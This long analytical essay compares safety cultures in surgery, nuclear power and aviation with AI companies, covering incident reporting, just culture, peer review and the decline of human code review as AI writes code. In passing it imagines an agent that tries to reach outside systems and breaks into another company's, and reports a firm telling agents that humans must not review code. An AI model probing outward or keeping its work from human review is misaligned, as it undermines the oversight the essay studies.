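In the survey, 26 of 39 surgeons felt that a report was a complaint about a person, not about a problem. Senior surgeons and trainees disagreed most about authority. Sixteen of the 24 seniors thought that people in authority were open to concerns about safety, but only three of the 15 trainees did. Senior surgeons who wrongly believe they are open to concerns may never find out, because the people who could tell them stay silent. The survey was small, though, and about two thirds of the people invited did not reply.

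Bany Hamdan, Javison and Alharbi (2023), in *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, had a much better response. They surveyed staff at a cancer centre in Riyadh in 2019, and 211 of 250 replied. The staff agreed that the following would hinder them from reporting:

| Reason | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Not wanting to get into trouble | 60.7% |
| Worry about legal action | 59.2% |
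| Worry about disciplinary action | 49.3% |
| Possibly being blamed unfairly | 48.3% |
| Unsupportive colleagues | 39.8% |
| Never getting any feedback | 33.6% |
| A form that takes too long | 33.6% |
| Forgetting when busy | 30.8% |

The respondents' values do not seem to have been the obstacle to reporting. More than 84% rejected hiding or denying an error to protect themselves, although people rarely admit to this even in an anonymous survey. Respondents worried more about managers and lawyers than about their colleagues' contempt, and only 20% agreed that colleagues humiliate someone who makes an error. Measures that raise psychological safety would leave part of the problem in place, because a supportive team leader can do little about a lawsuit.

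More nurses than doctors also worried about disciplinary action (55% against 37%), while more doctors said they forgot to report when they were busy (46% against 31%). When asked what would help, nearly all the doctors chose education about the purpose of reporting, and fewer chose anonymity. Only 35 doctors took part, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that a promise of anonymity may encourage junior staff to report more than it encourages experts who doubt that a report is worth their time.

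### Reports that nobody answers

Experts are easier to persuade to report incidents if they can see what reports achieve. In the American survey, 28 of 39 surgeons believed that supervisors acted on safety concerns, but 25 of 38 said they did not hear about changes made in response to reports. The hospital may have been fixing problems but still losing reports because it didn't tell staff what their reports had changed. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ngo and others in which a physician replied to every doctor's report within a week, explaining what had resulted from it. The share of reports that came from doctors doubled. More reports do not necessarily mean safer care, but replying within a week takes little effort.

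A hospital that receives thousands of incident reports can't respond to them all properly, and the safety researcher Carl Macrae thinks collecting so many is a mistake. In *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016), he argued that health care had copied aviation's forms but neglected what airlines do with them. Hospitals urged staff to report everything and then counted the reports, sometimes as a measure of safety. They put far less effort into investigating the few incidents that could have taught them something new, and into checking that anyone had made the recommended changes. Macrae thinks the purpose of a report is to start an investigation, so a small number of well-chosen incidents is more useful than a large database.

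The surgeons' survey supports the same conclusion. Anderson and colleagues complain that staff use the system to report workplace quarrels that have little to do with patients, and that hospitals lack the people to sort through the reports. NASA also receives far more reports than it can study in depth, but experts read every one, choose which to analyze fully and report urgent hazards to someone who can remove them.

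One difficulty with Macrae's critique is that staff cannot always tell which incidents will be instructive. If they report only what looks important, they will leave out near misses whose importance is not yet clear. NASA accepts every report and has experts select from them afterwards, which is expensive. An AI company could keep the cost down by using a very short form, but it would still need people with enough time and knowledge to read the reports.

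### How a just culture decides a case

Even a well-run reporting system needs a just culture for people who may have done something wrong, and someone has to decide how its rule applies to each case. A scheme that the engineer and lawyer David Marx popularised in American hospitals sorts behaviour into three kinds. Suppose an engineer at an AI company leaves a sandbox with an open route to the internet:

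- **Honest error.** She mistypes a setting. The company supports her and finds out why nothing caught the slip.
- **Risky habit.** She skips the check by a second person, because her team usually does when it is busy and she no longer thinks of this as dangerous. Her manager coaches her and deals with whatever makes the shortcut attractive.
- **Recklessness.** She knows that this agent has tried to reach outside systems, and opens the route anyway to finish sooner. The company disciplines her.

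The amount of damage should not affect how much an engineer is blamed for a mistake. The same typing error might do nothing or might let an agent into another company's systems, and the engineer is no more to blame in the second case. The FAA does not fully follow this principle, since a pilot who reports a mistake loses protection from punishment if the mistake ended in an accident.

Reason also suggests asking a jury of peers whether a competent colleague might well have done the same. If they say yes, blaming the individual is pointless, and the organisation should look for the cause in the training, tools or schedule.

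The test does not detect bad practices that a whole team shares. If everyone on the engineer's team has stopped doing the second check, every colleague will truthfully say that they would have skipped it too. She should not be punished, but the team has a serious problem. The normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA would easily pass the test. A panel that hears "any of us would have done that" should therefore ask about the team.

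### Who draws the line?

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, considers the scheme less objective than it looks. In *Just Culture: Who Gets to Draw the Line?* (2009), he argues that people create culpability when they describe what happened, rather than finding it in the act itself. The manager might say that the engineer ignored a required check, while the engineer might say that she did what everyone did to meet a deadline the manager had set. Both accounts fit the facts, but the first makes the engineer reckless and the second makes her manager part of the cause. Dekker therefore thinks the important question is who has the power to choose between them.

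The distinction between a risky habit and recklessness is especially open to this objection, because it depends on what the engineer knew at the time. After an accident, the danger seems obvious, and people find it hard to believe she hadn't seen it. The FAA's list of factors for deciding on a penalty includes whether the violation was deliberate, what hazard the person should have foreseen and the "attitude of the violator". Two officials could easily disagree about all of these.

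Defenders of just culture can accept that culpability depends on how an act is described and still keep the rule. Somebody will judge the engineer whether or not the company has a written standard, and without one her manager has more freedom to decide. Courts will still rule on culpability. People who have been hurt can also reasonably expect someone to answer for real recklessness. Most cases are also clear. Few people would call a mistyped setting reckless, or defend someone who knowingly let a dangerous agent out.

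The reply is a convincing reason to have a line, but it doesn't answer Dekker's question about who draws it. Before an incident happens, a company has to name the people who will decide. They should include peers who know the work and exclude anyone who set the deadline or would look bad if the schedule turned out to be the cause. The person under review should be able to give her own account and appeal the decision. These precautions follow from Dekker's argument, though there is little evidence about which kind of panel staff trust most.

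Aviation reduced the problem by separating the people who learn from a report from those who can punish its author. NASA's analysts never have to decide whether a pilot was reckless, and the FAA has published most of its conditions for leniency in advance. The FAA still decides what counts as inadvertent, so Dekker's objection applies to it too, but only in cases it learns about from a source other than the report. An AI company lacks this separation if its senior leaders both receive reports and decide what happens to the people involved.

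## When does peer review make a group answerable for its members' work?

Unlike NASA's analysts, surgeons both learn from their colleagues' mistakes and punish them. In the 1970s the sociologist Charles Bosk, whom Sirrs cites on surgeons' moral code, spent 18 months observing the surgical training programme at the University of Chicago. He sorted the errors he saw into four kinds, which the Association for Academic Surgery's *Quasi-normative error* lists:

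- A technical error is a failure of skill, such as a stitch that leaks.
- A judgemental error is a poor decision, such as operating on a patient who is too weak to survive.
- A normative error is a breach of duty that any surgeon would recognise, such as hiding a complication from the senior surgeon.
- A quasi-normative error goes against one senior surgeon's personal preference, such as closing a wound with staples when he likes stitches.

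The surgeons in Bosk's *Forgive and Remember* (1979) forgave errors of technique and judgement that nobody repeated, because every surgeon makes them. They did not forgive a trainee who hid a complication, because they could no longer rely on anything she told them. They also lost patience with a trainee who kept making the same technical error, which they took as a sign that she did not care enough to learn.

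The weak point of this code is its treatment of quasi-normative errors. A trainee could get into serious trouble for breaking a rule that the surgeon in the next operating theatre did not follow, so some of what the group enforced was merely obedience to a particular surgeon.

### The morbidity and mortality conference

Surgeons practise much of this forgiveness at the morbidity and mortality conference, a regular meeting where a department reviews its recent deaths and complications. Angelos, a surgeon and ethicist at the University of Chicago, writes that the most senior trainee involved in a case usually presents it. Colleagues then ask what went wrong and what the team might have tried instead. Angelos writes that the tone of these meetings has changed since he was a trainee, but the central question is still "What could I have done differently?"

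In the department Bosk studied, senior surgeons often stood up and took the blame for what went wrong under their supervision. He called this putting on the hair shirt. It taught trainees that a surgeon could admit a failure and remain respected. It also confirmed who was in charge, since a junior could not have confessed so freely. Anyone who glossed over a case in front of the department risked turning a forgivable error into a breach of duty. Punishment for such breaches mostly came later, in rebukes on the ward and decisions about which trainees to keep.

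Surgeons were not always so willing to answer to one another. Russell's (2025) history of the conference describes an earlier form in which the responsible surgeons could attend and comment, but nobody expected them to. Some people apparently feared that the audience would think badly of them. By 1983 the body that accredits American residency programmes required all of them to hold the conference, but many specialties that do not perform procedures then used it to present an interesting case without analysing what had gone wrong.

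UCSF (2003) describes a study of what happens in these meetings. The lead researcher, Edgar Pierluissi, trained nine residents to sit in and record whether each case involved an error and whether the error harmed the patient. Surgeons discussed errors much more often than internal medicine specialists did. An accrediting body that requires a department to hold these meetings evidently can't make it examine its own mistakes.

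Even a frank conference covers only part of the work, because it starts from bad outcomes. A surgeon who forgets to prescribe protection against blood clots will not hear about it there unless the patient develops a clot, and he could forget many times before one does. Damage that takes years to appear is never discussed there. The surgeon Karen Deveney discusses a 2018 study which found that the cases surgeons bring to the conference mostly differ from those identified by hospitals' official safety indicators. She concludes that hospitals should leave the conference as it is, but the mismatch is also a good reason not to depend on it.

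### Looking for patterns

Reviewing cases one at a time can also hide a pattern. *Rethinking Peer Review* (Moore, Pichert and colleagues, 2006) describes a Dr G, whom patients have sued five times in seven years. A committee of his peers examines each lawsuit and decides that he met the standard of care. The committee may be right about every case and still not know why patients keep suing him.

Doctors in New England, at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee and in California's prisons tried to judge patterns of work instead. All three reported large improvements, but none of their studies had a comparison group. Other researchers later supplied one for New England.

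#### Heart surgeons in northern New England

In 1986 the federal government published death rates for patients at 5,500 American hospitals. Surgeons in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont thought the figures were unfair to hospitals with sicker patients. According to Sipkoff's *Cardiologists Call Collaboration Heart of Effort To Improve Care*, they set out to prove the government wrong with their own data. After two years they had records of about 3,000 coronary bypass operations. *The 30-Year Influence of a Regional Consortium on Quality Improvement* (Iribarne, Leavitt and colleagues, 2020) reports that death rates ranged from 2.3% to 5.7% across hospitals and from 2.2% to 9.3% across surgeons. Differences between patients did not explain these gaps.

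The group responded in 1990 and 1991 by giving surgeons and hospitals regular feedback on their results, training them in quality improvement methods and sending teams to visit one another's hospitals. The feedback reports showed individual surgeons' results without names. Visitors watched in the operating theatre and noted where the nurses stood, how the anaesthetist worked and where the team kept its drugs. Afterwards they told their hosts what they had seen, without criticising it, and wrote a report once they were home. One of the founders thought the most valuable part was the drive, because colleagues who rarely had time to talk at work spent hours together in a car.

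*A regional intervention to improve the hospital mortality* (O'Connor et al., 1996) followed all 23 heart surgeons in one region. Among 6,488 bypass patients treated after the intervention, 74 fewer died than the researchers expected from the patients' condition, a reduction of 24%. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

A general improvement in heart surgery is a much likelier explanation. Ghali, Ash and colleagues, in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (1997), studied neighbouring Massachusetts, which had no statewide programme for reporting results. Its death rate after bypass surgery fell from 4.7% in 1990 to 3.3% in 1994, a 42% drop after adjusting for patients' risk. This was comparable to the drop in northern New England, and rates for older patients were falling in much the same way across the country.

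A later comparison was more favourable to such programmes. In *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, Hannan, Vaughan Sarrazin and colleagues (2003) examined Medicare patients from 1994 to 1999. In regions that published surgical results or ran improvement programmes, the odds of death were 21% lower than in the rest of the country. But those regions could have been safer already, and in most of them the gap did not widen. The exception was New Jersey, the only region to start its programme during the study, where deaths fell significantly. Together, these studies suggest that sharing results may help, but they don't justify crediting the New England surgeons with the whole 24%.

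The group's effect on its own surgeons is clearer. Those who had attributed their results to their patients learned that this was false, and accepted it because the data were their own. Mark Chassin, a former health commissioner of New York State, doubted that others could copy the group. He put the method's chance of working in New York at close to zero because the state had too many institutions, "too many egos, and too much competition".

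#### Vanderbilt's messengers

At Vanderbilt, the pattern under review is patients' complaints. According to Vanderbilt Health's *30 years of changing health care culture* (2026), the programme grew out of a pilot that began in 1995, and in 2002 its founders published evidence linking complaints to the risk of a lawsuit. Pichert, Hoffman and colleagues explain how it works:

1. A hospital's patient relations staff write down every complaint, and Vanderbilt's coders sort them into categories such as communication, billing and treatment.
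2. A formula gives each doctor a risk score, in which recent complaints count for more.
3. If a doctor's score stands out, usually among the worst 3% to 8% of the group, a trained colleague visits. This messenger shows the doctor how the score compares with other doctors' scores, locally and nationally, and hands over the full text of the complaints.
4. The messenger does not threaten the doctor or prescribe a remedy. Most doctors are expected to work out for themselves what to change.
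5. If two or three rounds of visits make no difference, the doctor's superior takes over and draws up a plan. Formal discipline is the rare last step.

The programme advises against sending a friend or a direct competitor as the messenger. Allegations of crimes or serious misconduct go directly to the authorities, without a friendly visit first.

Pichert and colleagues followed the programme at Sanford Health, a largely rural hospital system in the American Midwest. Over six years, messengers visited 124 doctors. Of these, 60% substantially improved their scores, 33% did not improve and 7% left. Sanford also estimated that it saved more than $4 for every dollar it spent, assuming that the programme caused a quarter of the fall in the cost of lawsuits.

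Many of those doctors would probably have improved without a visit. Complaints rise and fall partly by chance, and the programme picks doctors when their scores are unusually high, so their next scores will tend to be lower anyway. Researchers could measure this effect by delaying the visits to some doctors, chosen at random, but nobody seems to have done so. In *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, Schultz, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found only two recent studies of peer programmes of this kind, both without a control group. None of the 18 studies they reviewed on reducing complaints and claims measured whether patients came to less harm.

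The evidence that doctors will do the work is better. Sanford's messengers followed the procedure more than 95% of the time, and Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *PARS Process* reports more than 300 partner hospitals and medical groups. Professionals who would resent a manager's criticism will apparently listen to the same facts from a colleague, at least when the first conversation carries no penalty.

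#### The doctors in California's prisons

California's prison doctors faced much harsher treatment. In 2005 the state admitted that poor medical care was needlessly killing a prisoner every six to seven days. Its own expert said the prisons had hired any doctor with "a license, a pulse, and a pair of shoes". A federal judge removed the prison medical system from state control. Court experts had found that peer review in the prisons was bogus or missing, so the system's senior doctors set up a single statewide committee.

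*A case for revisiting peer review* (Hill, Martelli and Kuo, 2018) describes how this committee investigated doctors. When a review of a prisoner's death raised doubts about a doctor, the committee read up to 60 of the doctor's other patient records, looked at the results of any outside competence test and interviewed the doctor if necessary. It could then withdraw the doctor's right to treat patients. Between June 2005 and July 2007 it took action against 56 doctors. Others left when they realised that someone would examine their work.

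Prisoners' age-adjusted death rate from natural causes averaged 138.7 per 100,000 a year from 1998 to 2006 and 106.4 from 2007 to 2009. Hill and colleagues credit the removal of dangerous doctors for the decline, because most of the system's other improvements, such as electronic pharmacy records and training in chronic disease, did not take effect until 2008 or later.

This timing rules out only some explanations. The prisons had also raised doctors' salaries, started to insist on better qualifications and recruited many new doctors, so the committee shares the credit with the people who did the hiring. The fall is also surprisingly large. In a population of about 171,000 prisoners, it amounts to roughly 55 fewer deaths a year, while reviewers had judged only 66 deaths in 2006 to be preventable or possibly preventable. Better doctors would have had to prevent nearly all of those to account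 for the fall. By the second half of 2009, the death rate had climbed back to about its late 2004 level. Hill had helped to run the reforms, though he says he was a critic of hunting for bad doctors until he saw the figures.

The result probably does not apply to an ordinary hospital, where far fewer doctors are incompetent. But of these three arrangements, only the prison committee regularly stopped people from working, and a purely friendly system would have done little to protect a patient whose doctor could not recognise a heart attack.

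### Hostages of each other

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission told the American nuclear industry to set and enforce its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year, the electricity companies that owned reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how the companies saw their position. Another serious accident at any plant might turn the public against all of them, so even the best operators had a selfish reason to worry about safety at the worst-run plants.

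INPO regularly sends a team to every plant, made up of its own staff and experienced people on loan from other companies. The team spends about two weeks watching operators and maintenance crews, and discusses its findings with the plant's managers and the company's chief executive. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the chief executives at a yearly meeting, so a chief executive whose plant did badly has to sit among his peers while they look at its rating.

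A bad score is expensive as well as embarrassing. The companies insure their plants through a mutual insurer that they own together. The insurer requires them to belong to INPO and considers their ratings when it sets premiums.

Rees did not think shame and premiums were enough. For years INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and got little response. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down because its operators had been sleeping on duty. Early the next year, INPO's president told the owner's board that the company needed major changes, and its two most senior executives soon left. The company could ignore its peers' criticism when it had no consequences, but paid attention once the regulator had shown that it would close a plant.

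American reactors ran much more reliably in the years after INPO was founded, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because every plant was a member, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the regulator was tightening its own rules at the same time. INPO's visiting teams have also missed serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, down to a thin inner lining. The damage had developed over years, while both INPO and the regulator were inspecting the plant.

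Secrecy helps companies be candid with INPO, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the quality of its reviews. A campaign group sued to see safety reports that INPO had given the regulator in confidence, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the regulator withhold them.

Most of the companies also had a monopoly in their own region, so a visiting engineer from another company was not competing for the plant's customers. Chassin's doubts about New York's hospitals would apply more strongly to companies that compete for the same customers, as AI companies do.

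### Bristol

The heart surgeons at the Bristol Royal Infirmary faced no comparable pressure. *Learning from Bristol* (2001), the report of Ian Kennedy's public inquiry, estimated that 30 to 35 more babies under a year old died after open-heart surgery there between 1991 and 1995 than at a typical English unit. The death rate was probably about double the average.

The surgeons' colleagues had plenty of evidence. Bolsin, the anaesthetist who raised the alarm, arrived in 1988, wrote to the hospital's chief executive in 1990, and then collected figures with a colleague. The unit also met to discuss its results and sent its figures to a national register. The surgeons explained the deaths much as the New England surgeons had at first, saying that their patients were unusually sick, the numbers were too small to mean much, and results would improve with practice.

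The New Englanders tested this excuse and found it was wrong. At Bristol, managers left such questions to the doctors, and nobody with authority insisted on a test. One of the two surgeons, James Wisheart, became the hospital trust's medical director, so a doctor using the usual channels to complain about the results might have had to go to him. Outside the hospital, the health department and the medical Royal Colleges each had some of the information, but the inquiry found confusion about who should act on it.

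In January 1995 a group of the doctors met the evening before an operation on 18-month-old Joshua Loveday. Bolsin objected to going ahead, but the group decided to proceed, and Joshua died. The meeting was a kind of peer review, since qualified colleagues discussed the case frankly and in advance, but most of them worked with the surgeon every day, and none was going to answer for the decision. In 1998 the General Medical Council struck off Wisheart and the chief executive, who was also a doctor. It barred the other surgeon, who had operated on Joshua, from operating on children for three years.

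### Two reviewers who miss the same faults

Colleagues who want to be honest can still miss one another's errors because they have learned the same habits. As an invented example, suppose two reviewers check a piece of work in turn and each misses 30% of the faults.

If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults, and their misses are independent, the second will miss 30% of the faults that the first missed, so 9% of all faults will pass both reviews.

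Now suppose the reviewers trained together, and 20% of faults are of a kind neither of them can see. Each also misses 12.5% of the remaining 80%, which is another 10% of the total, so each reviewer still misses 30%. Together, they miss all of the faults neither can see and 12.5% of 12.5% of the rest, which adds 1.25% of the total. About 21% of faults get through.

| Number of reviewers | Faults missed if misses are independent | Faults missed with the shared blind spot |
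|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 30% |
| Two | 9% | 21.3% |
| Three | 2.7% | 20.2% |

In the first case, the second reviewer catches 70% of the faults the first missed, and in the other case only 29%. A third reviewer from the same group would catch almost nothing more, and a hundred would still miss a fifth of the faults. Replacing one of the pair with an outsider who is no more skilled, but whose misses are independent of the other reviewer's, would cut the share of faults both miss from 21% to 9%.

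A manager who tested the reviewers separately would not notice the difference, since each scores 70%. She would have to give both the same work and check whether they missed the same faults. Real reviewers probably fall between the two cases. Engineers who review one another's code on the same team are likely to share some blind spots, and so are nuclear engineers from different companies who trained on similar reactors. An outsider also has to know enough to find the faults, because a reviewer who independently misses 90% of them is less useful than a colleague with a blind spot.

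### Correction or mutual protection

A group of peers is more likely to correct its members if it cannot choose what it sees. The New England surgeons recorded every bypass operation, and Vanderbilt counts every complaint that reaches its partners' staff. But at a morbidity and mortality conference, a department can spend the hour on an interesting case and leave out an embarrassing one. Complete records alone would not have saved Bristol's patients, because the figures already existed. Somebody must also be responsible for reading the figures and asking for an explanation.

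Reviewers also need to be able to report unwelcome findings without suffering for it. Vanderbilt keeps competitors and close friends from reviewing each other, and INPO's visiting reviewers return to their own companies after two weeks. Bolsin had to keep working with the people he criticised, and he eventually moved to Australia. Outside assessors at AI companies would be in a similar position if the company could end their access whenever it disliked their findings.

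The group also has to act when a colleague does not improve. Vanderbilt starts with a private talk, which is enough for many doctors, and refers the others to someone with authority over them. INPO had the backing of insurers, boards and finally a regulator. Outside pressure usually came first, as it did at Texas Tech and Eastern University. The New England surgeons were responding to a government report, the nuclear companies feared for their industry, and a judge had taken over the prisons. A group that can safely ignore outsiders has little reason to take on the unpleasant work of judging its members.

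Powers like these make it more important to treat the person under review fairly. The prison doctors' union feared that the committee would blame individuals for the system's failures, but it supported peer review as long as non-physician state employees did not control it. The committee heard from the doctors it investigated and sometimes cleared them. Between June and September 2007, it suspended 12 practitioners, restricted three doctors and restored the rights of two others. Hill and colleagues think this care helped the committee win support, although they have little direct evidence of what the doctors felt.

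A group can do all of this and still protect itself at other people's expense. Hill and colleagues cite a 2017 check of five hospitals for American veterans, which found that the hospitals had reported only one of nine disciplined doctors to the appropriate authorities. Hospitals often press doctors to resign in a way that avoids a formal report, because reporting leads to long and costly disputes. Most of the doctors who left California's prisons probably still practise elsewhere. Their former colleagues no longer have to answer for their work, and their new colleagues may not know to watch for problems.

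## How do safety cultures form in AI research groups?

Surgical trainees learn from senior surgeons which errors their colleagues will forgive, as those surgeons did when they trained. AI companies have had less time to develop such a code. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and some of their founders still run them. In *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985), the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein explained how young companies acquire habits.

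In Schein's account, founders start with beliefs about what will work and hire people who share them. If the company succeeds, its members keep working the same way, and after enough success they stop seeing it as a choice and teach it to newcomers as the right way to work. Schein distinguished these unspoken assumptions from the values an organisation states and from its visible features, such as forms and meetings. An AI company can say that safety comes first while its staff assume they can fix any problem after launch.

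Staff learn which beliefs matter by watching their leaders. Schein thought they learn most from what leaders measure, where leaders spend money, whom they promote or dismiss, and how they behave in a crisis. People learn quickly in a crisis because they are anxious and remember what got them through it. Written policies and organisation charts have a weaker effect, and staff tend to disregard a policy that conflicts with what leaders do.

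Schein advised the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation for many years. Its founder, Ken Olsen, hired clever engineers, gave them a lot of freedom and expected them to argue until the best idea won. This worked well while the company was small. As it grew, the arguments turned into fights between groups defending their own projects, and managers could not agree on what to drop. Compaq bought the company in 1998. Schein concluded that the habits behind its early success had later kept it from adapting. He judged the company with hindsight, so the case illustrates his theory but does not test it.

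### What researchers bring from universities

Many AI researchers trained in university machine-learning groups. A doctoral student in such a group usually chooses a problem with her supervisor, picks her own methods and builds her reputation by publishing papers. Referees see only the finished paper, and hardly anyone else outside the group examines how it ran its experiments unless they involved people or animals. A machine-learning group also has little equipment that could injure anyone, so it has no inspectors like those Texas Tech's chemists resented.

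The field does have strict habits for checking results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, lists shared benchmarks, reproducibility checklists and the release of code and data. He argues that these habits suit research into what a system can do on average, whereas safety researchers have to show what it will not do even in the worst case. A 99.9% success rate is excellent for most purposes, but a safety researcher needs to know what happened in the other 0.1% of cases.

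Navaie checked ten papers on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue acceptable goals. Nine discussed their limitations seriously and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. Navaie classified all the papers himself. With only ten papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. The test is also strict, because a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself.

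Researchers kept much of their freedom when they moved to companies. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, published an account of his year there. According to Particle.news' *Former OpenAI Engineer Details Chaotic Slack-Driven Culture, Prompting Fresh Scrutiny*, he described staff starting projects on their own initiative, which led to overlapping work and several code libraries for the same purpose. He also wrote that OpenAI promoted people mainly for having good ideas and carrying them out, which is close to what Olsen encouraged at Digital Equipment. OpenAI also grew from about 1,000 employees to 3,000 in a year.

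Companies restrict their researchers' freedom to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal vetting of papers and could hold back strategically important ones for six months. DeepMind said its teams could still publish. When a company withholds a paper, its researchers lose the one kind of outside review they are used to, and they may have no review of their conduct to replace it.

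### What engineers bring from software companies

Software engineers are more used to having colleagues examine their daily work. An engineer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, which shows the old lines and the new ones. A colleague reads it, asks questions or requests corrections, and approves it before the change becomes part of the product. Where review is strictly required, an engineer can't put weak code into the product without showing it to someone, whereas a researcher with a weak paper can choose not to submit it.

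Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments. Participants said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but the reviews had less to do with defects than they expected. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code, kept the team aware of changes and produced alternative solutions.

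Review can still improve quality. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and others in which participation in reviews predicted how many defects users encountered after release. This is a correlation, and teams that review carefully may also be careful in other ways. Code review also shows reviewers only part of an experiment. A decision to give a model internet access may appear as one changed setting among hundreds of lines, with no explanation of why it matters.

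The blameless postmortem begins after something has gone wrong. John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, popularised the term in 2012, drawing on Dekker's work on just culture. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of its handbook for engineers who keep large systems running, explains the procedure:

1. Teams agree in advance which events require a postmortem. Common triggers are lost data, an interruption that users notice, a slow repair and a fault that the monitoring missed. Anyone with a stake in an event can also ask for one.
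2. The people involved write down what happened, what it affected, what caused it and what will prevent it from happening again. They assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had.
3. Senior engineers check whether the draft goes deep enough into the causes and whether the repairs have the right priority.
4. The team shares the document as widely as is useful and files it where others can find it. New engineers sometimes act out an old incident as an exercise.

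Google also publicly rewards candour. At a company meeting in 2014, an engineer described how his new release had brought down a critical service for four minutes before he rolled it back. He received two bonuses from his peers and applause from an audience that included both founders. If Schein is right, thousands of employees learned more from that applause than they would have from a policy. Google credits its postmortems with reducing outages, but the chapter gives no figures for this.

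An AI company would need different triggers for writing up incidents. Google's common triggers wouldn't require anyone to write up an odd line in a model's summary, because it doesn't interrupt service or cause data loss.

Engineers also learned to release software quickly and in small steps. They run automatic tests on a change, give it to a small share of users, watch for trouble and reverse it if necessary. Some of Google's teams limit the risk with an error budget. A service that is meant to be available 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, the team stops releasing new features until the service is reliable again.

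This method depends on being able to undo mistakes. The engineer at the 2014 meeting could restore the old version in minutes, but nobody can undo an agent's break-in to another company's systems that way. The error budget for such break-ins would have to be close to zero.

### When AI writes the code

AI tools now write much of the code that engineers used to write and review themselves. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affected a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

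The company reached its target in the tenth month, when AI was writing about 90% of pull requests. By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each person had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review containing a human-written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
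| An automatic review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. Of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of the 310 had no human review, about nine times as many. This rough calculation treats the first column as the early 2025 level. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

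He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that only undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. But these measures would miss security holes, rare failures and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. They would also miss many of the benefits Bacchelli and Bird found in review, because a team can lose its shared knowledge of the code long before anything breaks.

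The comparison over time cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and did not develop frontier models. But the study shows how a target can change a habit without anyone deciding to change it. The chief technology officer counted merged pull requests, which did not measure the decline in how much of the code people read.

Automatic review does not necessarily solve the problem. In the developer survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), people who used AI reviewers did not report less difficulty keeping up. An AI reviewer may also share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code. In an extreme case, the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that humans must not review code.

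Projects closer to AI research show a similar trend. Bodkin and colleagues examined open-source AI projects run by 224 organisations. Excluding accounts that submit huge numbers of changes automatically, people still reviewed roughly 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and somewhat fewer of those that did. But by mid-2026, the number of comments reviewers wrote per line had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-written changes and to 46% for the rest. This rate is only a rough sign of how closely reviewers read, because longer, wordier code would lower it even if they were just as attentive.

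Staff at AI companies also describe losing touch with the code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore and that researchers are losing the will to take ownership of work done by models. Anthropic quoted an employee as saying that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These are individual remarks, but neither person was resigning or campaigning against their company.

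### Release schedules and the people who leave

David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, after three and a half years at OpenAI. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company judges whether a model is too dangerous to release. He said that his former colleagues are smart and "try to make good choices", but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

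Robinson traced the problem to the company's early success. OpenAI's staff had bet correctly that larger models would be more intelligent, and he thought this left them too confident that they could solve problems as they arose. OpenAI releases a system, finds out what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Robinson thought this approach made periodic failures inevitable, and that failures were becoming more serious as models became more capable. His explanation closely resembles Schein's account of how success turns a belief into an assumption.

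An OpenAI leader who left after three and a half years had considered staying to change the culture from inside. But his team was so busy developing and testing systems that it had very little time for larger reforms, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*. He concluded that the incentive to be careful would have to come from outside. Professionals in hospitals and laboratories also rarely began such reforms on their own.

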